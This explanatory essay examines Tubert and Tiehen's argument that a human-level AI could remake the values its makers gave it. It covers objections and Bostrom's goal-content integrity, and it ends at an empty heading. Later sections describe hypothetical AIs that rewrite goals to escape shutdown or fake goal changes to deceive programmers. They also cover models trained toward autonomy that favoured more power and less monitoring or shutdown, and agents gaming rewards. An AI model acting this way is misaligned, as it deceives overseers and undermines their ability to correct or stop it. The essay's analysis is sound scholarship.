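# Justin Tiehen on existentialist risk and AI value misalignment

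## Justin Tiehen's work and the ideas behind the argument

Justin Tiehen is a philosopher of mind at the University of Puget Sound in Tacoma, Washington. He and Ariela Tubert, his colleague and spouse, argue that an AI as intelligent as a human could remake its own values, so nobody could guarantee it would keep the values its makers gave it. Tubert and Tiehen call this danger existentialist risk. The name comes from the existentialists, philosophers such as Jean-Paul Sartre who thought that people make themselves who they are through their choices.

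Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from AI research. Value alignment means making an AI system's values or behaviour accord with human values. An AI can behave as people want without sharing their values. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison behaves as its makers wish, but it might not value anything. In the abstract of "Existentialist risk and value misalignment", Tubert and Tiehen treat safe AI as AI for which the value alignment problem has been solved. That is narrower than some uses of "safe", since an AI that shared its owner's values perfectly could still do great harm for a bad owner. An earlier joint paper starts from the observation that people's values often fail to match their behaviour or each other, which makes it less clear what an AI should be aligned with.

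Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or many intellectual domains. This definition concerns only ability, so it leaves open whether an AGI would be conscious. The phrase "all or many" also means that an AGI could fall short of humans in some domains. This matters because the argument depends on the human ability to make existential choices (choices that transform who a person is, including what they most deeply value).

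Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. That definition is not fully settled. *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025) considers whom "our" covers in the phrase "our future", and whether it might include superintelligent AIs. Existentialist risk, by contrast, concerns where an AI's values come from. An AI that rewrote its values might end up with murderous ones, but also with harmless ones or better ones than it started with, so existentialist risk could be high even when the risk of extinction was low.

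Blackman states the claim more strongly than Tubert and Tiehen do. In *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with both philosophers, he presents them as arguing that aligning an AGI's moral values with ours is impossible. In their abstract, Tubert and Tiehen write that the two goals, safe AI and AGI, "stand in tension with one another".

Tiehen has also written about the long-run future on his own, in "The Problem of Simulated Evil" (2025). The paper concerns longtermism, here the view that we should aim to bring about the best possible future. Using a new version of the problem of evil, he argues that any reason to believe our world is a computer simulation is also a reason to think the longtermist project will fail or has already failed.

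### Mental causation and physicalism

Tiehen came to AI from metaphysics. According to his University of Puget Sound faculty profile, *Justin Tiehen*, he received a BA in philosophy from the University of Chicago in 2000 and a PhD from the University of Texas at Austin in 2007, and he works on mental causation, physicalism and the normativity of the mental. Physicalism is, roughly, the view that nothing exists over and above the physical. Physicalists eventually have to address the problem of mental causation.

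Physicalists generally accept that the physical realm is causally closed, meaning that a physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When a thirsty person reaches for a glass, then, neurons and muscles already account for the arm's movement. If the thirst is distinct from the neural activity, it seems to play no part in causing that movement. Reductive physicalists answer that the thirst is something physical. Nonreductive physicalists want to hold that the mental is distinct from the physical but still causes things, so they have to explain how.

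In his early papers, Tiehen works through the possible replies. In "Disproportional mental causation" (2011), he offers counterexamples to Stephen Yablo's influential account, on which mental states and their physical realizers compete to be the cause. In "Psychophysical Reductionism without Type Identities" (2012), he provisionally grants the case for reductive physicalism. In a 2019 paper in *Mind*, he instead defends a version of nonreductive physicalism in which physical events constitute mental ones, much as a lump of clay constitutes a statue.

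Tiehen has also criticized the standard argument for physicalism, which starts from the causal closure of physics and concludes that minds must be physical to affect the world at all. In 2015 he objected that the argument is circular at best, so its premises cannot support its conclusion. In *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, the philosopher Alyssa Ney (2022) defends the causal argument against this objection and remarks that philosophers widely regard it as the most compelling argument physicalists have. Tiehen published further doubts about inferring physicalism from physics the same year.

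### Functionalism

Tiehen's functionalism is the part of his work that bears most on machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that something is a mental state of a particular type because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not because of its internal constitution. Pain is the usual example. On a rough functionalist account, to be in pain is to be in some state that tissue damage typically causes and that in turn causes winces and groans. Philosophers traditionally assume, for the sake of the example, that the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, fills that role in humans. In a Martian with a quite different biology, the inflating of some other organ might fill it. Philosophers call the state that fills the role its realizer, and the possibility of many different realizers multiple realizability.

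In 2015 Tiehen extended the approach to things that did not happen. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, most people would say that the failure caused the death, though a failure is a strange sort of thing to be a cause. *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences* treats such omissions as functional entities, which are what they are because of their causal roles. Tiehen also notes in the paper that philosophers increasingly state physicalism itself in functionalist terms, as the view that everything is either physical in a narrow sense or a functional entity that the narrowly physical realizes.

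A year later, in *Physicalism Requires Functionalism*, Tiehen (2016) defended a stronger link between the two doctrines. He defines the physical by what it excludes, an approach called the *via negativa*. On this definition, a property is physical exactly when it is not fundamentally mental and no fundamentally mental property could realize it. From this he argues that physicalists must be functionalists of some kind. This includes even type identity theorists, who hold that pain is one particular kind of brain state and seem to be functionalism's natural opponents. He argues that they must be "realizer-functionalists", who can say that pain is the firing of C-fibres, but only because that firing fills the pain role. Presumably the reason is that if a state were painful as a brute fact, whatever it did, then painfulness would be a fundamentally mental property, and physicalists deny that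 there are any.

### A mind out of nothing

Tiehen's *The Absentminded Professor* (2024) argues that an absence could fill the role of pain. The argument has two premises. The first is that absences can be causes and effects, as with the gardener. The second is that functionalism is true of the mind, including consciousness, so the role is all that counts.

Tiehen adapts a familiar story in which a surgeon replaces a brain bit by bit with computer parts. He imagines replacing the C-fibres with a chamber that sometimes fills with Dr. Pepper and sometimes empties. The chamber is wired up so that tissue damage typically causes an absence of Dr. Pepper, and the absence causes winces and groans. He then does the same for every other mental state, using other absences. The result, the Absentminded Professor, has no brain, but its states stand in the same causal relations as Tiehen's own, so a functionalist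 must credit it with the same mental life.

He draws two puzzles from this. The first extends an old one. It is already hard to see how firing neurons could give rise to consciousness, and it seems even harder to see how an empty mug could. The second is aimed at physicalists. Philosophers generally hold that a realizer must entail what it realizes. If a world could duplicate every physical thing in ours and also contain a unicorn, then the physical facts about our world do not entail that it has no unicorns, and nothing physical realizes their absence. Physicalists usually respond by adding a further fact, to the effect that "that's all" there is. Tiehen thinks this response is acceptable enough for unicorns but less so when the absence is somebody's pain.

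A natural reply to the soft-drink case is that the pain may be realized by the state of the physical device that responds when the chamber is empty. Tiehen has another case to which this reply does not apply. An empty region of outer space is empty partly because the region next to it was empty a moment earlier; if an asteroid had been there, moving the right way, it would have arrived. Networks of such absences must be very common, and he thinks it inevitable that a few of them match, by chance, the causal pattern of a mind. If so, functionalism implies that space contains conscious ghosts. So does a weaker principle held by David Chalmers, who is not a physicalist but thinks that, as a matter of natural law, anything with the right functional organisation is conscious. Tiehen supports the claim of inevitability by arguing that absences are plentiful and easily enter into causal relations,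 but he does not estimate how often they would form a pattern as intricate as a mind's.

One could avoid Tiehen's puzzles by denying that absences cause anything. Tiehen replies that human bodies seem to depend on such causes (motor neurons trigger muscle contractions by preventing a protein from shielding certain sites), so denying them might imply that ordinary people, like the Professor, have no minds. He then turns to two robots that respond identically to every input. In one, silicon states fill all the mental roles. The other uses the absence of a voltage to encode a binary zero, which engineers can easily arrange. If absences cannot fill mental roles, then only the robot without voltage absences is conscious, and its twin is a zombie, which in philosophy is a being that behaves intelligently but has no conscious experience. Tiehen finds this way out of his puzzles "awfully implausible".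 He would rather not give up functionalism either, and he ends the paper without a solution.

For AI, this means that having a mind depends on causal organisation, not material. The 2016 thesis concerns physicalism in general, so applying it to machines is an inference, but in the 2024 paper Tiehen himself suggests that something plastic or metal may realize pain in AI devices of the near future. This does not settle whether any existing machine has a mind. Two systems can give the same answers through different internal causes, so a functionalist can deny that a talkative machine thinks or feels on the ground that its organisation is wrong. Tiehen's later papers on language models and on consciousness are sceptical about machines, which is consistent with his views here. However, he cannot easily say that a computer lacks some human capacity merely because it is a computer.

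### The collaboration with Tubert

Tubert brought ethics, action theory (the philosophy of what it is to act and decide) and existentialism to the joint work. According to the University of Puget Sound's *Ariela Tubert*, she double-majored in computer science and philosophy for her first degree at New York University, then earned a doctorate at Texas in 2005, two years before Tiehen's. She teaches the university's course on existentialism, and a paper she published alone in 2023 has "existential choices" in its title.

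Since 2022 the couple have shared the James M. Dolliver professorship to study the humanities and artificial intelligence together, according to the University of Puget Sound's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2023 they won $147,840 from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds humanities research, to complete a book, *Robot Existentialism: Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Rationality*. NEH's *August 2023 Awards for Dangers and Opportunities of Technology* (2023) lists Tubert as project director and Tiehen as co-director.

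The grant for *Robot Existentialism* was one of more than 1,400 humanities grants that the Trump administration terminated in 2025. The American Historical Association's *NEH Grants* (2026), a court exhibit that reproduces a list of awards to cancel as of 1 April 2025, shows $104,658.18 paid out and $43,181.82 remaining. In May 2026 a federal judge declared the cuts unconstitutional and ordered the agency to restore some of the money, WXXI News (2026) reported, but it is unclear whether Tubert and Tiehen received the rest of theirs. The book does not seem to have been published either. The University of Puget Sound's profile of Tubert, which lists an article from 2026, still describes it as a book project and does not include it among her published works.

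For now, the argument is available only in the articles, each of which has two publication dates, one online and one in print. "Value alignment, human enhancement, and moral revolutions" went online in 2023 and is in *Inquiry* 68(4), 2025, pages 1248–1270. "Existentialist risk and value misalignment", the main statement of the argument, went online in 2024 and is in *Philosophical Studies* 182(7), 2025, pages 1609–1626. The pair have since written an article on love between people and chatbots and a paper on superintelligence and consciousness, and they gave a public lecture titled "Dating a Zombie" at their university in November 2025.

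The idea of the "limits of rationality", a phrase from the unfinished book's subtitle, connects Tiehen's interest in minds with Tubert's in choice. When the grant came through, Tiehen told the University of Puget Sound that AI researchers often equate intelligence with rationality, so that building an intelligent machine means building one that follows the principles of decision theory and statistics. He and Tubert think this omits a "non-rational element that is essential to our own human intelligence and agency".

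## Why human-level AI might choose its own values

Tubert and Tiehen base their case on the idea that human intelligence includes the capacity for existential choices. In Blackman's summary of their view, whoever creates an AGI also gives it "the intellectual capacity needed for freedom".

### Sartre's student

The classic source for the idea is Sartre's 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. Sartre starts with the example of a paper knife. A craftsman knows what the knife is for before making it, so its essence comes before its existence. Sartre, an atheist, thinks nobody designed human beings, so for them existence comes first, and they make themselves into something by what they do. If Tubert and Tiehen are right, the same would be true of a sufficiently intelligent AI, even though it has makers who intended it for some purpose, as the paper knife does.

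Sartre's main example is a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him by getting to England and joining the Free French Forces. But his mother lived alone with him, and he knew that his leaving would leave her in despair. He would certainly help her by staying, whereas going might help a whole nation or achieve nothing, since he could easily get stuck in a camp in Spain or end up with a desk job.

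Sartre considers what might decide the matter and finds that nothing does. Christian teaching tells people to love their neighbour, but the student's neighbour could be his mother or the men already fighting. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means doesn't settle it either, because the student risks using somebody whichever course he takes. He could trust his feelings, but Sartre thinks only staying would prove that he loved his mother enough to stay. Even if he asks for advice, he is still choosing, since he picks the adviser and has a fair idea of what each one would say. Sartre's answer was "You are free, therefore choose".

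Sartre leaves the story there, but suppose the student goes to fight. At first he misses his mother and wonders whether he was wrong. He trains, makes friends, loses some of them, and after a few years thinks of himself as a soldier. When the war ends, he takes a posting overseas and writes home at Christmas. He once cared about his mother's happiness roughly as much as the freedom of France, but now it hardly affects his decisions. The student would have been appalled to know he would become this man, who now finds his younger self rather sentimental. If the student had wanted to guarantee that his later self would share his values, he would have failed, even though he never reasoned badly. In this sense, the capacity for existential choices is also a capacity to become misaligned with one's earlier self.

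### What reasons can settle

Tubert (2023), in *Existential choices and practical reasoning*, offers an explanation of why the student's reasons did not settle his choice. On her account, a person's reasons depend on their normative outlook, which is roughly their motives together with their way of seeing the world. A devoted son sees his mother's loneliness as a powerful reason to stay, while a committed soldier sees it as a sad consequence of the war. An existential choice is a choice between outlooks, and since a person's outlook determines their reasons, that choice is nonrational. It is not irrational, because the student makes no mistake whichever option he chooses.

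The same gap appears in decision theory, where a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability). Suppose that by a son's values, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0. By a soldier's values, staying is worth 0 and reaching the fighting is worth 20, but the student has only a 40% chance of reaching it, so leaving is worth 8. If he gives the son's values a weight of *w* and the soldier's values a weight of 1 − *w*, staying scores 10*w* and leaving scores 8(1 − *w*), so he should stay if *w* is more than 4/9. But the theory doesn't determine *w*, and to choose it he has to make the original choice again.

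Choosing *w* is presumably an example of the "non-rational element" that Tiehen mentioned to the University of Puget Sound. An agent that follows decision theory can become extremely good at maximizing its utility function. It can also consider swapping that function for another, but it has to judge the swap by the function it already has. Sartre and Tubert think the student has no such fixed standard.

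Some philosophers think people can still choose rationally in such cases. L. A. Paul, who wrote *Transformative Experience* (2014), suggests that a person can do so by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. However, only some outlooks include a taste for discovery. Tubert notes something similar about Kierkegaard, whose readers disagree over whether anyone can have a reason to choose an ethical life over a life of pleasure. A wish to escape despair might be such a reason, but it depends on what the person already values. Ruth Chang holds that when people's existing reasons don't settle a choice, they can create a new reason by committing to one of the options.

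There may also be rules about how to choose when the reasons for each option don't settle the matter. According to *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025), it seems wrong to pick arbitrarily in these hard cases. In *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends*, Costella (2024) distinguishes two arbitrary ways of deciding between ultimate ends, and argues that "picking" is legitimate but "plumping" is impermissible. If she is right, the student can decide in the wrong way, but both options are still open to him.

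This dispute probably matters less for alignment than it first appears, because a designer would have difficulty predicting an AI's later values from its earlier ones whichever side is right. On Tubert's, Chang's and Costella's views, a person's starting values do not always determine the values they end up with. On Paul's view, the starting values can settle whether to take the leap, but the person still can't know in advance who they will be afterwards.

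Tubert also argues that existential choices show that people make every choice against the backdrop of an outlook that reason did not determine. The officer's choice of the faster of two trains is rational only given that he wants to reach his regiment. A chess program also picks its moves relative to an objective that it did not arrive at by reasoning, but it cannot adopt a different objective. Existentialist risk depends on the ability to choose a new background for one's choices, which is much less common than having a non-rational background, so Tubert's point does not by itself make the case about AI easier.

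### The argument in steps

Put together from Tubert and Tiehen's abstract and Blackman's description, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An AGI matches or exceeds human intelligence.
2. Human intelligence includes the capacity to make existential choices.
3. So an AGI would have the capacity to make existential choices.
4. Anything with that capacity may abandon the values its makers gave it.
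5. So nobody can guarantee that an AGI will stay aligned.

These steps support the conclusion that nobody can guarantee an AGI will stay aligned. They don't establish the stronger claim, made in the publicity for the June 2024 podcast, that alignment is impossible. The student was able to leave his mother, but he might have stayed. Similarly, an AGI could begin with good values and never give them up, even though it had the power to. It would then always have been aligned, although nobody could have guaranteed this beforehand. Alignment would be impossible if an AI counted as aligned only when its alignment was certain to last, but that standard seems too strict, because it implies that no parent has ever passed on a value to a child. The abstract's word, "tension", fits the weaker conclusion better.

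No one seems to have published a reply to the paper yet, so most objections to it have to come from work on related questions.

### Intelligence or motivation?

Step 2 is the most doubtful. The student was torn because he loved his mother and hated the occupation. Someone who cared about neither could have been just as intelligent and faced no dilemma. Perhaps the capacity for existential choices depends on a certain kind of motivation and is not part of intelligence. In that case an AGI, which Tubert and Tiehen define by its ability in intellectual domains, might lack that capacity.

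In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is, roughly, skill at finding means to whatever ends one has, and a system could have any amount of it without ever questioning its ends. General intelligence is broader, and on a natural reading it includes thinking about which ends to have. Step 2 is plausible for general intelligence but implausible for instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon think the standard argument that AI threatens human survival relies on the general notion in one premise and the instrumental notion in another. Tubert and Tiehen can avoid that mistake by using the general notion throughout, but then they need to give some reason to think that AI developers are building general intelligence in this demanding sense.

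Tubert and Tiehen seem to treat the capacity as part of intelligence. Blackman describes them as calling it an intellectual capacity, and Tiehen calls the non-rational element "essential to our own human intelligence and agency". That wording, however, covers only human intelligence. Feathers are essential to the flight of birds, but aircraft fly without them. Likewise, something could be essential to human intelligence and still be missing from a machine that was equally intelligent in some other way.

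Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, raise this kind of objection on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues against the assumption that a smart enough AI would have humanlike emotions and desires, such as empathy or a love of novelty. *Human Values Are Contingent* sketches how empathy may have arisen. In this account, our primate ancestors had to predict what other apes would do, then found it useful to model themselves as well, and natural selection used the same machinery for both. An AI with a different history might predict people very well without feeling empathy for them.

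The objection also applies to existential choices, though neither page discusses them and the capacity to revise one's values is not an emotion. Humans may be able to remake their values because evolution left them with several competing drives and no fixed ranking among them. If so, a system whose training gave it a single objective might never face the student's problem, however capable it became.

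One possible reply is that the capacity is useful. In a *Presidential Column* from the Association for Psychological Science, the writer remarks that humans have always faced an alignment problem with their children, who can change or even reject the values they inherit. The writer connects this with cultural change, because each generation meets a slightly different environment and has to invent different goals, values and norms to cope with it. If remaking values is part of how humans adapt to new conditions, then an AI that could not do it would be worse than humans at something important, and step 2 looks much more plausible. But the column describes change between generations, whereas Tubert and Tiehen are concerned with change within an individual. Engineers might also adapt the AI themselves, by updating its values whenever its circumstances changed.

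*Position Paper* (2025), on what to expect from AGI agents, reaches a similar conclusion without existentialism. It argues that general intelligence requires autonomy, self-motivation, lifelong learning and open-ended behaviour, and that these inevitably bring a capacity for dangerous behaviour, even in an agent whose only purpose is to serve people. On this view, a universally aligned AGI is no more realistic than a universally aligned human. The premises are easier to accept than step 2, because one can see why an agent that works alone for months would have to keep learning. But they support a slightly different claim, since an agent could behave dangerously without choosing its own values. It might keep the values it began with, or its values might drift as it learned.

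### Human performance without the capacity

Even if step 2 is true, step 3 depends on what it takes to match human intelligence. A system might be able to write a better essay on the student's dilemma than Sartre did, and give thousands of students in the same position advice suited to each of them, without being able to revise any of its own values. If AGI is a matter of performance, such a system would pass every test it is likely to be given.

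Mossakowski and Grass (2026) take up almost exactly this question in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. They define AGI as a system that reaches the level of 99% of human experts across a wide range of non-physical tasks and can work on its own for hours, weeks or longer. They then ask whether such a system would be a subject, which on their definition must, among other things, be able to develop and internalise its own norms. They take the long stretches of autonomous work as a sign that an AGI could meet some of the criteria, including the one about norms. But they find their definition of AGI too vague to give a clear answer, which they think has to wait for actual systems.

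Mossakowski and Grass also argue that today's language models act in accordance with the norms they learn in training but don't understand them, in the sense that the models could not produce similar norms themselves. If that is right, models have so far become skilled at tasks without gaining the ability to set their own norms. Their evidence is mostly that models sometimes deceive people or get around their instructions. This is fairly weak support, because a person who breaks a rule may still understand it.

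Tiehen's functionalism does not establish that a machine that writes the same essay as a student also has the student's mental states. Functionalism identifies mental states by internal causal organisation, and writing the same essay does not show that the machine is organised like the student.

Tubert and Tiehen could respond that choosing how to live is one of the intellectual domains in which humans are capable, so a system that can't do it has not matched them. Step 3 would then hold for an AGI that equals humans in all domains. But their definition also includes the words "or many", so some AGIs could lack this ability. To cover those systems, they would have to show that many other abilities depend on it and would be damaged without it. Tubert's claim that every choice depends on an outlook gives some support for this, but an outlook can be fixed, as it is in the chess program.

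Other writers treat the capacity as optional. Ethical Systems' *Against the "Value Alignment" of Future Artificial Intelligence* argues that it is good for children to rebel, and that we ought to give superintelligent AI the capacity to rebel too. That recommendation only makes sense if we could build a superintelligent AI without the capacity. Tubert and Tiehen have also written about AI systems that lack it. In a Bluesky post on their article about romantic chatbots, Tubert mentions chatbots with values "locked-in" to match those of their users. This is consistent with their argument, because a chatbot can be much less capable than an AGI. But it means they accept that locking works at some levels of ability, and step 3 implies that it stops working somewhere below the human level. It would be useful to know where it stops working and why.

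### From having the capacity to using it

Step 4 is only the claim that an AI with the capacity *may* abandon its values. Most people make few existential choices, and many keep much the same values their parents taught them for life. An AGI might be even less likely to change its values, since Nick Bostrom argues that most agents have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals, a tendency he calls goal-content integrity.

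Sartre would add that one can use the capacity without changing one's values. He thinks people cannot avoid choosing, so a student who stays home as a devoted son has chosen his values just as much as one who leaves. By the same reasoning, an AGI that kept its makers' values would have chosen to keep them. It would have become a co-author of its values, which is what existentialist risk is about, without any harm resulting.

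Even a low rate of change might not be very comforting. Suppose that an AGI has a one in a thousand chance of abandoning its values in a given year, and that a company runs a thousand copies. If the copies are independent, the chance that all of them keep their values is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Real copies would share a design and much of their training, so they would probably tend to keep or abandon their values together. That raises both the chance that none of them changes and the chance that a great many change at once. Nobody knows the true rate, and the argument gives no way of estimating it.

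The move from step 4 to step 5 also has a problem. Tubert's account shows at most that an agent's reasons do not settle an existential choice, and the choice might still be settled by its causes. Something in the student's brain presumably causes him to choose as he does, and a scientist with a complete enough description of that brain might have known that he would go. An AI is a physical system that its makers can copy, pause and inspect, so they might be able to predict its existential choices, or even prevent some of them, without any argument that would persuade the AI. Sartre could reply that human freedom is not subject to causes in this way, but that reply would be awkward for Tiehen, whose work on the mind takes seriously the principle that physical events have sufficient physical causes.

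This objection weakens the guarantee more in principle than in practice. As Mossakowski and Grass point out, understanding of how current general-purpose models work is limited, and developers who can't trace why a model gave a particular answer cannot certify what it would choose in a crisis about its deepest values. But this is ordinary ignorance, which further research might reduce. If it is the only obstacle to a guarantee, then the problem is a gap in the science of AI and has little to do with the AI's freedom.

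## Whether a capable AI would keep its original goals, and what follows for design

An AGI that could change its values might still have a good reason to keep them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. For example, if a robot that wants a clean house stops caring about mess, the house will probably get messier. So most agents have an instrumental reason to prevent changes to their final goals, which are the things they want for their own sake. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It doesn't apply to subgoals, so the robot would readily switch from sweeping to vacuuming if that cleaned the house better.

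Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. Humans usually value survival for its own sake, but a program can copy itself or move to another machine, so it may have little reason to protect any particular body. The robot could let a better robot replace it, provided the new one also had the goal of keeping the house clean.

### What the calculation assumes

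Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching its goal to making thumbtacks. Suppose it expects to make 90 tonnes of paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only 10 tonnes if it switches, because most of the metal will then go into thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares these futures only by how many paperclips it would make, so it keeps its goal.

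An existentialist can object that this calculation assumes the values that an existential choice puts in question. Sartre's student could have worked out how well each option served his mother, or how well it served France, but he had not settled which calculation to use. To put the AI in his position, suppose that switching would also produce 90 tonnes of thumbtacks and keeping the goal only 10. If the AI gives paperclips a weight of *w* and thumbtacks a weight of 1 − *w*, keeping the goal scores 90*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and switching scores 10*w* + 90(1 − *w*), so it should keep the goal if *w* is more than 1/2. Bostrom's reasoning sets *w* at 1, which accurately describes an AI that cares only about paperclips, but setting the weights for the student in advance would assume an answer to the question he was asking.

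So the existentialist objection limits goal-content integrity to agents that have a fixed standard for judging changes to themselves, rather than refuting it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental intelligence, and an agent with a fixed standard could have a great deal of that. Whether an AGI would be such an agent depends on whether human-level intelligence includes the capacity for existential choices, which is disputed.

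Goal-content integrity might also matter before any such choice comes up. Even an agent with the capacity for existential choices presumably has fairly settled values most of the time, and while it does, it has a reason to protect them. A son who was devoted to his mother, and who knew how easily speeches stirred him, could avoid the radio. An AGI might be able to protect its values much more effectively by editing its own code so that it could never reconsider them. Sartre would probably call this bad faith, his term for pretending not to be free, but if the edit worked, the AGI would no longer be pretending. An AGI that started out with the capacity for existential choices could therefore use it once to remove that capacity.

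### When an agent would change its goals

Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change its final goals on purpose. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. Others may have preferences about its goals, which can give it a reason to change those goals to satisfy or frustrate the preferences. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. If part of its goals would almost never affect what it does, it might delete that part to free up storage.

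In all these cases, the agent's present goals still support the change. Bostrom tries to explain some human changes in values the same way. A person who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, predicting that they will come to love it for its own sake. Perhaps they already want to become someone who cares about another person like that, or they want the experience of being a parent and the change in values comes with it. Tubert could accept this account of many parents. Her view requires only that some people's existing values don't settle whether to have a child, and for those people goal-content integrity doesn't determine the choice.

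Miller and colleagues develop the point about promises in the story that opens their paper. Some programmers discover that their paperclip maximizer has made itself roughly as intelligent as a human, and they worry that it will eventually turn them into paperclips. The AI considers promising to look after them, but it realizes that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off, and that the programmers probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires.

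Suppose the AI has only a 5% chance of staying switched on if it keeps its goal, and is sure to stay on if it changes it. On the earlier figures, keeping the goal is worth 0.05 × 90, or 4.5 tonnes of paperclips, while changing it is still worth 10. The AI should change its goal whenever its chance of surviving unchanged is less than one in nine.

An AI would do even better by pretending to change its goals than by actually changing them. Miller and colleagues agree, but note that other agents may be able to read an AI's code or infer its goals from its behavior. They conclude that an AI would usually change its goals only if it cared how others would treat it and others could at least partly observe its goals. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably not change them.

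Reasonable goal changes can also add up to a disaster for the agent that makes them. In another example, a paperclip maximizer allies with a thumbtack maximizer, and each adopts a goal split evenly between paperclips and thumbtacks so that the other can trust it. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from a three-way alliance are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the goals it had at the time. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was bad by its original goal, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

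This example partly supports Tubert and Tiehen's conclusion without relying on existential choices, since an agent that follows Bostrom's reasoning at every step can still lose its original values. But these changes are responses to incentives, and Miller and colleagues think other agents could at least partly predict them. A designer worried about them could try to change the incentives. This would help less with an existential choice, because the agent's existing goals don't determine how it will respond.

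### Any goal, but for how long?

Goal-content integrity is closely related to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a goal of our choosing would be easy.

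Tubert and Tiehen's argument seems compatible with the orthogonality thesis at any given moment. A highly intelligent AGI could be fully committed to counting grains of sand today. But their argument, by inference, casts doubt on whether an agent that intelligent could hold every goal permanently, because one capable of existential choices might come to question why it pursues the goal. Bostrom leaves some room for limits of this kind, noting that minds able to modify themselves may face constraints over time, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The existentialist case would reverse his example, with the agent's intelligence undermining its goal.

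Miller and colleagues limit the thesis in a different way. They distinguish a strong version, on which nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, on which the two are compatible in at least one environment. Their examples count against only the strong version, because an AI surrounded by rivals may have to give up a goal it could have kept if it were alone.

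In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends orthogonality against the related objection that a superintelligence would be clever enough to see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Dung accepts that it could probably reconsider its goal and might write excellent papers on ethics. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to act on its conclusions, since doing so would probably mean fewer paperclips.

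Humans look like a counterexample, because they reflect on their final goals and change them. Dung suggests that a human's final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Humans would then be as stable as the paperclip maximizer, and Sartre's student would have kept his final goals whether he stayed with his mother or left her. But this kind of stability wouldn't guarantee alignment, because an AI could keep equally basic drives forever while changing every value its makers cared about. A guarantee would have to cover the values that people actually revise.

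*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects orthogonality altogether for real-world intelligence. It appeals to the frame problem, roughly the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a task, and treats this problem as an intrinsic limitation of computation. This may be a good reason to doubt that anything could be a perfect maximizer. But some people pursue a single aim for fifty years despite limited knowledge and attention, and an imperfect AI could presumably do the same.

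### Evidence from current models

Dung also replies to the comparison with humans by arguing that many current AI systems get their final goals from a process independent of their intelligence. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some of what it does, and they can make it very good at earning almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles, with great skill, because this earns more points than playing the game as intended. This is fairly good evidence that ability and goals can vary independently in narrow systems. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of complex real-world skills from just any reward.

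Language models are a more interesting case, since they can discuss their values. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models on three "constitutions", or sets of written principles. The first described a generic helpful and harmless assistant. The second described a virtuous agent in roughly Aristotle's sense, with autonomy, dignity and a commitment to excellence in its own projects. The third, based on Aristotle's infamous account of the "natural slave", described an agent that takes its ultimate goals from humans.

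For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues had a model criticize and rewrite answers to difficult requests, then trained other models on the rewritten answers. In some experiments they tried to convert a model that already had the generic safety training into a virtuous or subordinate one. They then tested the models for attitudes that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as wanting more power or less monitoring. In some tests they asked the models about these attitudes directly, and in others they gave the models realistic tasks.

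The more virtue training the models received, the more of these attitudes they showed, and the subordinate models showed the fewest. The simplest explanation is that the training instilled these values, since the virtuous models' constitution praised autonomy. These models resemble Sartre's free agents in being more inclined to stand their ground and resist outside control, but a model that seeks autonomy because its developers trained it to do so has not yet chosen anything for itself.

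The results also provide little evidence about goal-content integrity. One of the study's sample prompts is a question about whether the model would let a human overseer shut it down or change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without justification. A refusal is the sort of answer we would expect from Bostrom's reasoning, but a model could also refuse because dignity is a value in its constitution. The models also had no control over their training, so the researchers could retrain them regardless of their answers.

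It is hard to say what would count as evidence of self-authored values. Researchers might find a model that replaced a trained value with a new one, gave up something to act on it, and kept to it across many situations, when nothing in its training or instructions seemed to explain the change. The change could still be a side effect of training that nobody had traced. But the student's values also had causes, including his upbringing, so having causes can't rule out self-authorship. For a functionalist like Tiehen, the difference presumably depends on what kind of process produced the change, and whether the agent's own deliberation played the right part in it. Testing for that would require a much better understanding of what happens inside these models. It would also help to study systems that keep memories and pursue projects for months, because developers usually fix a model's weights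 after training, and a change in values during one conversation may not carry over to the next.

### Three options for designers

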